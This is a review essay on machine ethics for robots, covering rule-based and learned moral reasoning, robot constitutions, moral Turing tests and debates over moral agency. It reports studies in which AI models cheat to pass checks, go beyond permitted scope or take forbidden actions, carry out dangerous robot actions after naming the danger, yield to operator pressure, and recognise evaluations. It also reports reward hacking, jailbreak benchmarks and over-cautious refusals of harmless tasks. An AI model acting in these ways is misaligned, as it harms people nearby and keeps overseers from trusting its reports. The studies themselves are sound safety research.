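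The researchers ran 750 tests on a small wheeled robot connected to a workstation, using simulated sensor readings. The system chose the expected response every time and took 76 milliseconds on average. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, although that prototype did not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but the case for the rules themselves rests on interviews with four academic experts. The experts disagreed on some points, such as whether refusing to share a patient's data without consent protects autonomy or simply obeys the law.

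Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combine a small language model with a fixed rule. The model has learned from labelled examples to estimate whether a described action is wrong. A formula turns its estimate into a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

Here p is the probability that the action is unsafe, U is the model's uncertainty, and V is the variance of its two probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the robot arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. As the model becomes more confident, U falls and V rises, so a confident verdict that an action is safe adds to the risk through V.

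The model classified about 73% of examples correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. A conservative safety filter, which is what Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor, should miss fewer unacceptable examples and raise more false alarms than this. Its error on new examples also rose during training, a sign that it was memorising. They tested it on written descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks, so it is some way from being ready to stop a real arm.

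*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in a shopping centre that has to decide whom to help first. Alice, who has a small child with her and is in a hurry, has asked for the toilets. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. Each has ranked the claims of different groups from 1 to 5. Bob gives 5 to people with small children, 3 to people in a hurry and 4 to the elderly. By his ranking, Alice's claim totals 8 and his totals 4, so the robot continues with Alice. By her ranking, the totals are 7 for her and 2 for him.

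The robot reaches this result by switching between the two profiles and revealing one fact at a time, until one profile favours the other person's claim. Alice and Bob take no part in the negotiation and do not learn each other's details. Reichert and colleagues tested 90 cases in simulation with ten fictional users. Every outcome matched the one they had worked out by hand. In separate timing tests, decisions usually took 1 to 1.6 seconds.

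Adding up the ranks can still give odd results. Alice ranks illness highest, at 5, and gives 3 each to hurry and to anxiety in crowds. An anxious person in a hurry would score 6 and go ahead of someone who is ill. Reichert and colleagues also assume that users mostly tell the truth about themselves, apart from a few emergencies that the robot can verify, for instance by scanning a boarding pass.

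### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

Briggs asks what would happen if the ethical reasoning were already perfect. He imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The robot refuses to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, but when told to go straight ahead, it walks into the tower because it has no way to work out that walking forwards would break the rule.

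After the programmer fixes this, the operator lies to the robot, saying that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot knocks the tower down. An improved version relies on its own sensors, so the operator tells it that the owner has given him the tower. The next version disregards claims from anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This stops the lies from working, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who gave such an order because he forgot which tower was which. To apply a rule about drink cans correctly, the robot has to infer what its operator knows and intends, which involves some of the oldest unsolved problems in AI.

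Language models have made some of this easier, since they can discuss what a speaker probably meant. But a correct rule still gives the wrong answer if the robot has the wrong facts, and a robot in a sickroom has to get its facts from cameras, microphones and people who may be confused or lying. In the 750 tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, a test program supplied the facts, so the robot never had to find out whether the patient was in pain.

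## Robots that learn right and wrong

A top-down robot follows rules that people wrote for it, while a bottom-up robot learns how to behave from experience, as people learn much of their own behavior. Wallach describes placing an agent in an environment where it can try different courses of action and earn rewards for morally praiseworthy ones. The designers don't have to supply a finished ethical theory, since the agent is supposed to discover what is moral.

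### Tuning, evolution and education

In the least ambitious version, ordinary engineering, designers build a robot, watch it fail, adjust it and try again. Winfield could have improved his dithering rescue robot this way. Only the engineer learns, so the result is still operational morality, however many rounds it takes.

In simulated evolution, a programmer fills a simulated world with programs that behave in different ways and leaves them to deal with one another. The computer then copies the most successful ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Wallach mentions the theory that natural selection favoured cooperation and fairness, and Danielson and others looked for something similar among simulated creatures. A program that cheats its partners may do well at first, but honest programs do better once most of the survivors refuse to deal with cheats.

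In 1950, Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. Wallach thinks a moral education for machines could draw on the stages of development that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described. Robots would have one advantage over children, because engineers could educate one robot and copy its software into the rest, although they would also copy anything it had misunderstood.

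### What to reward

All these methods need a measure of success. If the computer copies the programs that score the most points in a game, it will breed skilled players, but not necessarily moral ones. To breed moral programs, the programmer has to specify what makes one program more moral than another. Top-down designers got stuck on the same question. Wallach admits that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how anyone could usefully define it.

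An invented example shows how easily the reward can go wrong. A robot carries parcels across a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the river. Its programmer gives it 10 points for each delivery and 20 for each person it pulls out of the water. A robot that learns only from these numbers may learn to knock people in and then rescue them. If the programmer deducts 15 points for each person knocked in, the robot still gains 5 points each time. Deducting 25 would remove the gain, but to choose that number the programmer must already know that the robot's behaviour is wrong.

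Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that general rules cannot capture morality, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. The pleasure an action would give is usually a reason to do it, but the pleasure a bully takes in an insult makes the insult worse. Particularism is somewhat encouraging for bottom-up designers because it suggests that people also have to learn morality from cases. But someone still has to judge the training cases, and a machine can match all of those judgements by relying on a feature that has nothing to do with why they were correct.

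### Emotion, company and other minds

Wallach doubted that reasoning would be enough, however a robot acquired it. He thought moral judgement in many settings also depends on what he calls supra-rational faculties, such as emotional intelligence, social skill and having a body among other people and animals. He suggested that consciousness, a grasp of what information means, and a "theory of mind" might depend on these faculties. A theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want, which Briggs's robot lacked when its operator lied about the drink cans.

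The Stoics wanted moral reasoning to be free of passion, and a computer seems ideally suited to this because it has no greed or temper unless someone programs them in. Wallach agrees that this is an advantage but points out that people often work out what is appropriate as they go, by reacting to one another. For example, a nurse who sees a patient flinch might change her tone before she has reasoned about it.

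How much emotional intelligence a robot needs depends on its job. Wallach thought a financial program could calculate people's welfare without any, whereas a robot in a hospital or a home would have to read people's feelings. A robot could do this without having feelings itself, and he left open whether any robot would need emotions or consciousness. He also wondered how people would react to a machine that could tell when they were depressed or lying. Engineers were already building some of these skills one at a time. Rodney Brooks, for example, built robots that relied on simple responses to nearby sensors, with no central model of the world. Wallach wrote that combining such skills in the hope that higher faculties would emerge was work for the future.

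### Virtue as a design

Engineers of complex machines usually combine a top-down plan with parts that they assemble and adjust from the bottom up. Wallach and Allen proposed this hybrid approach for morality, with virtue ethics as their model. A designer can describe virtues in advance, but the robot would have to acquire them through practice. Aristotle's account of learning virtue by practice had reminded Gips of neural networks.

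A care robot would be trained to be patient and truthful, and a separate set of rules would block any action that crossed a fixed limit, such as giving a second dose of a drug within four hours. The rules would stop some failures of training before they did harm, and the robot's training would guide it with patients whom the rules don't cover. This combination is sensible, but the rules block only what their author foresaw, so a robot could be unkind by hurrying every slow patient without breaking a rule.

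For years, no learning method was good enough for a proper attempt at teaching robots right and wrong. Wallach wrote in 2007 that building complex moral faculties from the bottom up would largely depend on technological breakthroughs. In 2008 researchers still judged machine learning too crude to teach robots morality.

### Models that learned from human text

Language models turned out to be such a breakthrough, although nobody invented them for this purpose. They learn from human writing, which is full of praise, blame, excuses and advice, and their developers then adjust them using ratings or written principles. The result is roughly a hybrid of the bottom-up and top-down approaches, with most of the moral content coming from the writing and some correction from the developers.

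Delphi was an early attempt to apply this kind of learning directly to morality. Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and their colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million judgements that people had made about everyday situations, so it learned to predict what those people would say. This avoids having to define "most moral", but it substitutes the opinions of a particular group. Delphi's verdict on the mashed potatoes suggests that it had also learned to react to alarming words. General-purpose models now discuss such cases fluently without special training in moral verdicts.

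Researchers disagree about how much this fluency matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. It takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem," in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports another of their worries, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model that reasons like Kant for one user and like Bentham for the next may give each an excellent answer, but a hospital could learn little from those answers about how a robot using the model would act on the ward.

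Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to assess the reasoning behind models' moral verdicts. They scored five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving the reasons they provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. On standard written cases, the models generally did better than people without philosophical training. When the researchers mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. This matters more for a robot, because in a sickroom, for example, it would have to pick out the relevant facts itself.

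A later test, described in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), had more favourable results. It added morally irrelevant noise to cases and checked which features eight models picked out. The noise changed how many features the models listed, but had little effect on what the lists meant. This stability is evidence against the crude word-matching that misled Delphi. A model could still be consistently wrong, since the method does not compare its answers with human ones.

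### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A programmer can now put the English text in front of each request to a language model. The team, at Google DeepMind, calls such a text a constitution and had a model write many of the rules.

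The method starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then generates situations and instructions for the new picture, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids a robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. A process called auto-merging combines rules into a constitution, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. In auto-amending, a model searches for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this several times.

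The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. Some questions come from hospital records of injuries. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, prompting the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

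| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Appeal to a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
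| 128 rules drawn from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues emphasise the top average of 84.3%, but most of the improvement over having no constitution comes from the adversary test. In normal use, the longest constitution beats no constitution by only 4.1 points, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, which was vaguer for the model without a constitution. Amending greatly improved some constitutions but made the Three Laws worse.

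The "good person" result is the most interesting for virtue ethics. In normal use, this short text did better than the one of nearly 300,000 characters. It relies on what the model has already learned about good people, so it stops being useful when the prompt reverses the model's idea of good. Long, specific rules are more reliable in that case because a model can apply "do not leave the fenced area" without any idea of goodness. This is a reasonable argument for combining the two, with the model's learned judgement for ordinary use and specific rules in case something corrupts that judgement.

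The rules still need judgement. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because the banana counted as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues note that people disagree about the egg as well.

Google DeepMind has since added more tests. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced one in July 2026 that measures whether the model supervising a robot refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Another, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed in November with 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) puts the newest supervising model's resistance at 99.5%, up from 82% for its predecessor, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind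 unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but they cover only deliberate trickery, and a robot can also do harm while following an innocent request.

### Stating a norm and acting on it

A model can usually state that bleach and acid should not be mixed, but this doesn't show that a robot under its control would refuse to mix them. Researchers can now test this directly because general-purpose models can operate robots without special training. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and seven broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile. The broken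 dishes may show only clumsiness, so a useful test of conduct has to distinguish a model's choices from its lack of skill.

Models that recognize danger in text can still break safety limits when working from images. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models identified the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They then gave models a robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the responses broke those limits. Many of these mistakes probably come from misjudging weights and grips, which is a failure of perception more than of values.

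*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) describes an experiment designed to control for this. Each of its eleven tasks combines an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the model is asked to put away samples that need to stay cold, but one of them is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is meant for reagents. The model's input always includes the information that reveals the danger. Alt varied the model's role, from answering a question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm one command at a time. When the model refused, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without giving any new facts.

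Across six models, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% of episodes in conversation to 47% when the models controlled a robot arm. Three models that anyone can download accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10% in both settings. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report.

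The operator's first reply, a simple reassurance, caused about three-quarters of the reversals. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot, it acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and gave way under pressure in 54 more. OpenAI's models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pressure. When they controlled the robot, they also left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, so some of their good record may come from caution about anything that looks like a laboratory.

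Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found worse results for leading closed models. They tested five requests, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. In 612 trials on a real robot, six models that directed the position of its grippers refused 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Giving the models a list of the objects did not help. With that list, models that planned for a robot in words refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, but models controlling the arm never refused.

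Sun and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. A model may be unsure what an item is, mistake it for something else, identify it but not infer the danger, or understand the action but not object to it. Only the last kind is plainly a moral failure, and the clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly identified a doll and stabbed it on request, although it had refused to in text. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so the example is better evidence that the model's stated norm did not carry over to its actions than that the act was wrong.

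The two experiments produced different results for OpenAI's models, although both tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Alt's robot had a command for speaking to its operator, which may have made it easier to object. Alt also counted dangerous actions, whereas Sun and colleagues counted refusals, and a robot that does not refuse may still fail to cause harm. Neither study tested these explanations. Both support the main point that a developer cannot infer how a robot will behave from how its model answers questions.

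Software agents show the same separation. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often agents cheat by getting a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models can presumably explain why cheating is wrong, so something other than knowledge of the norm must account for the difference.

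Gray Swan's explanation of why models cheat resembles the case of the robot that knocks people into the river. The company, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that a model rewarded in training whenever its work passes a check may find ways to pass without doing the work. It thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent that cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities and had 50 of them in a day would have about a one in three chance of cheating at least once.

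In tests of hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or took an explicitly forbidden action. All five leading models cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Like the laboratory robot with the bleach, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

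### An agent that learns reasons

In these models, nobody can point to where a moral reason enters the decision. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that holds moral reasons in a separate unit, so people can see where they enter. The agent still learns practical skills through reinforcement learning, the standard form of learning by reward, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more points.

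The agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into dangerous water, and people who have already fallen in and will drown unless it saves them. Let B stand for the fact that someone is on the bridge and D for the fact that someone is drowning. The agent's moral knowledge then consists of two rules and a ranking:

- B → do not push anyone in
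- D → rescue the person in the water
- if the agent cannot do both, the rescue comes first

These are default rules, which work much like Ross's prima facie duties. The agent uses them in this order:

1. It checks which morally relevant facts are present.
2. It applies the matching rules to derive its obligations.
3. If it cannot meet all of them, it uses the ranking to decide which to follow.
4. It passes each obligation it is going to follow to a part of the program designed to carry it out.
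5. If it has no obligations, it carries on with the delivery.

The fourth step treats prohibitions and tasks differently. A "shield" enforces the rule against pushing by removing any move that would break it from the agent's options. The shield can only block moves, so the rescue needs a neural network trained with rewards to reach a person in the water. This division also stops the robot from pushing people in to earn points for saving them, because the shield blocks the push when nobody is drowning.

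The agent may start with no moral rules. If it passes a drowning person and continues with its delivery, a "moral judge", which might be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the second rule. If it later waits behind someone on the bridge while a swimmer goes under, the judge tells it that the rescue mattered more, and it adds the ranking. From a reward of minus 20, the agent would have learned only that something had gone wrong. The judge's feedback also specifies what went wrong, and anyone can read the resulting list and correct it.

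In Dargasz's first tests, a prototype learned its reasons from this kind of feedback and acted on them. The tests used simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-following program as the judge. They show that the parts work together, but the program already contained the right answers, so its feedback was immediate and consistent. A committee of stakeholders would hesitate and contradict itself.

Dargasz acknowledges that the framework also neglects consequences and their probabilities. One example is an agent that pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, whose reasoning Dargasz calls arguably sound. But the water is just as dangerous for the person pushed, and the ranking would still lead the agent to push if three people stood in the way and the drowning person had only a 10% chance of survival. The judge could add an exception for such a case, but only if someone anticipated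 it.

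## Whether a robot that behaves ethically is ethical

If Dargasz's delivery robot always worked as intended and never left anyone to drown, people would be glad to have it near a river, but many would hesitate to call it good. Gips illustrated his 1991 paper with "before" and "after" pictures of a robot and asked whether the robot could ever earn its halo.

He compared this with a question about language that the philosopher John Searle raised in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room while people outside pushed Chinese writing under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he uses a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, and his answers make sense to the people outside. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, since he follows one without understanding Chinese.

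A robot could work in the same way, with a clerk who receives coded readings from its cameras, looks them up, and sends back the codes that move its arms. The robot could pull a child out of the water without the clerk ever learning that there was a child. If the clerk deserves no credit for the rescue, it is hard to see why a computer chip doing the same job would deserve any.

Gips thought Searle's example raised the problem of other minds, because we observe only what people do and infer that they have minds. He thought giving a robot moral credit also raised the problem of free will, since a creature might have to choose good conduct to get credit for it.

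### Moral Turing tests

One approach is to judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do. Turing proposed this for intelligence in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a moral version in which the conversation is limited to morality. Nobody has to choose an ethical theory first, because people who disagree about Kant and Bentham can still agree on whether they can identify the machine.

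Someone can talk well about morality without acting well, as a con artist does when discussing honesty. Allen, Varner and Zinser's other version of the moral Turing test, in which the judge reads descriptions of actions, avoids this problem but still rewards resemblance to human beings, including their faults. Suppose people keep inconvenient promises 80% of the time and a robot always keeps them. A judge who reads about enough of these promises will identify the robot by its reliability, so the robot will fail unless its designers program it to break one in five.

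Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative test, which a machine passes if the judge does not rate it less moral than the human. The test does not penalize a machine for behaving better than a human, but a machine could pass easily if it were compared with a petty thief. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, points out that people often act immorally and do things they might not accept from a machine. An overall comparison can also hide a terrible failure. A care robot might treat 99 patients more kindly than a nurse would and leave the hundredth on the floor, and a judge might still prefer it. Proposals to compare armed robots with human soldiers have the same problem.

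Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject imitation as a basis for testing moral machines. A machine might pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning badly and happening to reach acceptable answers. To pass, it might also have to behave worse than it could. For example, a robot that could hear a patient's breathing change from the next room would have to ignore the change if human carers could not hear it. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to rely on verification instead, which means building reasoning processes that people can inspect and use to predict reliably how the system will act.

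Verification is more useful to a hospital, which has to know what its robot will do next week, not just how it did in a test. But verification is much harder to apply to a large neural network than to a short list of rules. The moral Turing test also has defenders, including Bohn, who argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and replied in 2025 to a paper on the subject by Diane Proudfoot.

### When people prefer the machine's answers

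For more than twenty years, people mostly argued about these tests. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran versions of both the original and the comparative test, which they believed nobody had done systematically before. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten actions were or were not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each action, the researchers chose a high-quality student answer and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

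In the final sample, 286 American adults compared the pairs on ten qualities. The researchers did not tell them that a machine had written half of the answers, and only seven people guessed. GPT-4 did better on seven qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, which meets the standard of the comparative test. Its lead was largest on intelligence, which has little to do with being good. On that quality it won about three more pairs out of ten than the students did, compared with only 1.2 more on virtue and no difference on compassion.

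The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants identify them. But its answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the others, and about 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference. The study cannot show which clue participants used.

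The passages explained why robbery or arson is wrong, which is easy to explain. Participants were also willing to judge from these short explanations which author was the better person, even though one author was GPT-4. Their willingness strongly suggests that people readily infer character from prose, but it is little evidence that GPT-4 had a character.

Beginners in philosophy are a modest standard. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that used twenty dilemmas from the column and asked participants which advice was more useful. To reduce differences in style,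 the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. This precaution addresses one weakness of the student comparison, but the study still tested advice rather than conduct.

People's opinions of a machine also depend on what they know about it. In an experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants gave a choice an average morality score of 53 when an AI made it and 62 when a human did. Their ratings of how permissible or wrong the choice was did not differ significantly, so the lower score may reflect their view of the AI more than of the choice. Human-like traits can have the opposite effect. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, emotional expressions, personal opinions and displays of confidence make people see a language model as more human, particularly when it gives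 moral advice. A company could add all of these to a care robot without changing any of its decisions about patients.

A newer problem with tests of conduct is that the machine may detect them. Some recent language models have shown signs of recognising when researchers are evaluating them. If a judge compares a person who believes the situation is real with a machine that suspects it is not, the machine's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do on a hospital ward, though its suspicion does not show that it would behave worse there.

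### The missing property

Even perfect evidence about conduct would not satisfy people who think that a moral agent needs something more. Their arguments usually have the same form:

1. A moral agent must have property P.
2. Robots do not have P.
3. So robots are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny either that moral agents need P or that robots lack it. The claim that robots lack P is much easier to defend for the delivery robot than for every machine anyone might build. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for P, and the argument is stronger for some than for others.

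Carissa Véliz argues that moral agents must be able to feel. Philosophers imagine zombies, creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences, and Véliz compares algorithms to moral zombies. On this view, nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. A machine that feels nothing can hold a list of values, perhaps with numbers to show their importance, but it does not value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

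This fairly describes the weights in Gips's formula. One objection to Véliz is that a doctor who has never had a migraine can understand that migraines are bad. She could answer that the doctor has had other pains, so the argument applies only to something that has never felt anything. Even such a robot might learn who is in pain, how severe the pain is and which drug relieves it. Véliz's argument gives a reason to deny that the robot appreciates what pain is like, but not to expect that it will fail to give the right drug.

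DeBaets thinks consciousness is too poorly defined to serve as a requirement and that decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. DeBaets would instead require a body that acts on the physical world, an ability to learn from the results, empathy, and the aim of doing good. DeBaets takes empathy to mean recognising that others have needs, so that a robot rushing to help can tell a toddler from a magazine rack. Engineers could test for this kind of empathy. But DeBaets also requires the agent to desire to be moral, and anyone who doubts that a robot can feel will probably doubt that it can desire.

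**Understanding.** Searle's example is the best-known argument that robots lack understanding. One reply is that the clerk, the rulebook and the robot's body may together understand that a child is in the water, even if the clerk alone does not, just as a person can understand Chinese though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing, and that signals from a camera would be only more symbols to him. He regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that some machines can think, but he claimed that running a program is not enough.

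DeBaets complains that Searle demands a vague "something" that machines can never have by definition. That is a little unfair to Searle, but the understanding he says the Chinese room lacks oddly makes no difference to its answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. Daniel Dennett took a more practical view, on which we may treat a chess computer as wanting to win if this helps us predict its moves. For a robot at work, "understanding" could mean using facts about people correctly in new situations. A robot without this ability will make mistakes, so engineers need to know if it is missing. The word could also mean whatever a perfect Chinese room would still lack, but no patient could ever detect the absence of that.

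Gips asks whether a creature must choose consciously and freely to count as ethical, and whether human free will differs in any essential way from a robot's. If free will means that earlier causes do not determine what someone does, a robot that follows a program does not have it, and people may not either. Adding a random number generator would make the robot's choices less predictable, but would hardly make the robot deserve more credit for them.

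Many philosophers hold a less demanding view, that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them. DeBaets takes a similar position, noting that circumstances and past actions limit everyone's freedom. In DeBaets's view, a machine that only follows its rules, and breaks down when they conflict, is still "a slave to programming" and needs at least some choice about which goods to pursue and how. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz for the view that robots that can use information to pursue their goals would show choice and intentional action.

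On this less demanding idea, robots could have some freedom, and a robot that weighs a patient's fear against her need for a drug has more of it than a lift does. But Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of code, and the robot had no way to object. Other people also help shape a person's character, but they can rarely reverse it so quickly and easily. This difference gives some support to the view that the robot's reasons belong to its programmer.

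Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges because an honest reputation is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but we would not praise him much for it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument about machines. They doubt that a program could match human moral judgement, but they think that even one that did would not be acting for the right reasons. They imagine a soldier who follows every rule of war but does not care about the people he might harm. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and Purves and colleagues think a machine is in the same position, because it cannot take a person's suffering as a reason to hold back.

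Dargasz's robot is a difficult case for this argument. It contains a readable rule that someone's drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue, and it attempts the rescue because of that rule. It seems closer than the shopkeeper to acting for a moral reason. Purves and colleagues could reply that the robot follows the rule with no concern for the swimmer.

Part of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. We often learn someone's reasons by changing the circumstances. If the shopkeeper cheats a child as soon as nobody can find out, he was honest for the sake of his reputation. Developers can likewise remove the rewards or the observers and see whether a robot still goes into the water to save the swimmer. If it does, that would show that its conduct depends on the swimmer's danger rather than on being rewarded or watched. The experiment is harder with a model that can tell when it is being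 tested, and no version of it would show whether the robot cares about the swimmer.

### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the dispute over P by defending what they called "mindless morality". They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** it and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate outside cause.
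- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it operates.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings, free will or intentions. Suppose a program learns to sort the patients waiting in a hospital and begins to put the sickest last. On their account, the program can be a moral agent and the source of an evil without being to blame, because they separate accountability, which means being the source of an action, from the responsibility that justifies blame. People can correct, disconnect or delete the program without supposing that it deserves this.

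The account usefully directs attention to a program that does harm, even when no individual intended the harm, but it counts too many things as moral agents. A mosquito interacts with its surroundings, moves under its own power, can learn to avoid some smells, and may give someone malaria. Few people would call it a moral agent, and those who did would probably mean only that it is dangerous.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, takes the opposite view, that the "weaker" ethical agents in Moor's scheme are not agents at all. A machine does not qualify because it models moral behaviour or because people use it in morally charged situations. Wandmacher accepts that a machine could be a moral agent, but it would have to be a full one, as a normal human adult is.

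This avoids the problem of the mosquito, but a sharp line is hard to reconcile with how children gradually become responsible for what they do. If human moral agency develops by degrees, Wandmacher needs to explain why a machine's could not. Drawing the line would also change very little for engineers, because a care robot that is only a "model" of moral behaviour still has to tell a confused patient from a competent one.

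### Building, praising and blaming

Allen and colleagues described the engineering task as getting machines "to act as if they were moral agents". For that task, a missing property matters only if its absence would affect what the robot does. A robot that cannot recognise distress, or that behaves well only when watched, needs more work. But an undetermined will would not help a hospital, which would prefer a robot that reliably brings the right medicine.

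Feelings may also matter for conduct. Perhaps only a creature that has been afraid can reliably tell when a patient is refusing a pill out of fear. If so, robots without feelings should do worse in tests that include frightened patients, and designers would have a practical reason to care about the missing feelings. Véliz's conclusion would stand even if the robot did as well as a person.

The arguments about agency bear more directly on praise and blame. We praise people partly for doing right when doing wrong would have been easier or more profitable. DeBaets notes that robots would probably be free of greed and lust for power, though they would have other failings, such as reading situations too literally. A robot that is never tempted to steal from a patient is safer than a person who is tempted and resists, but only the person has done something admirable.

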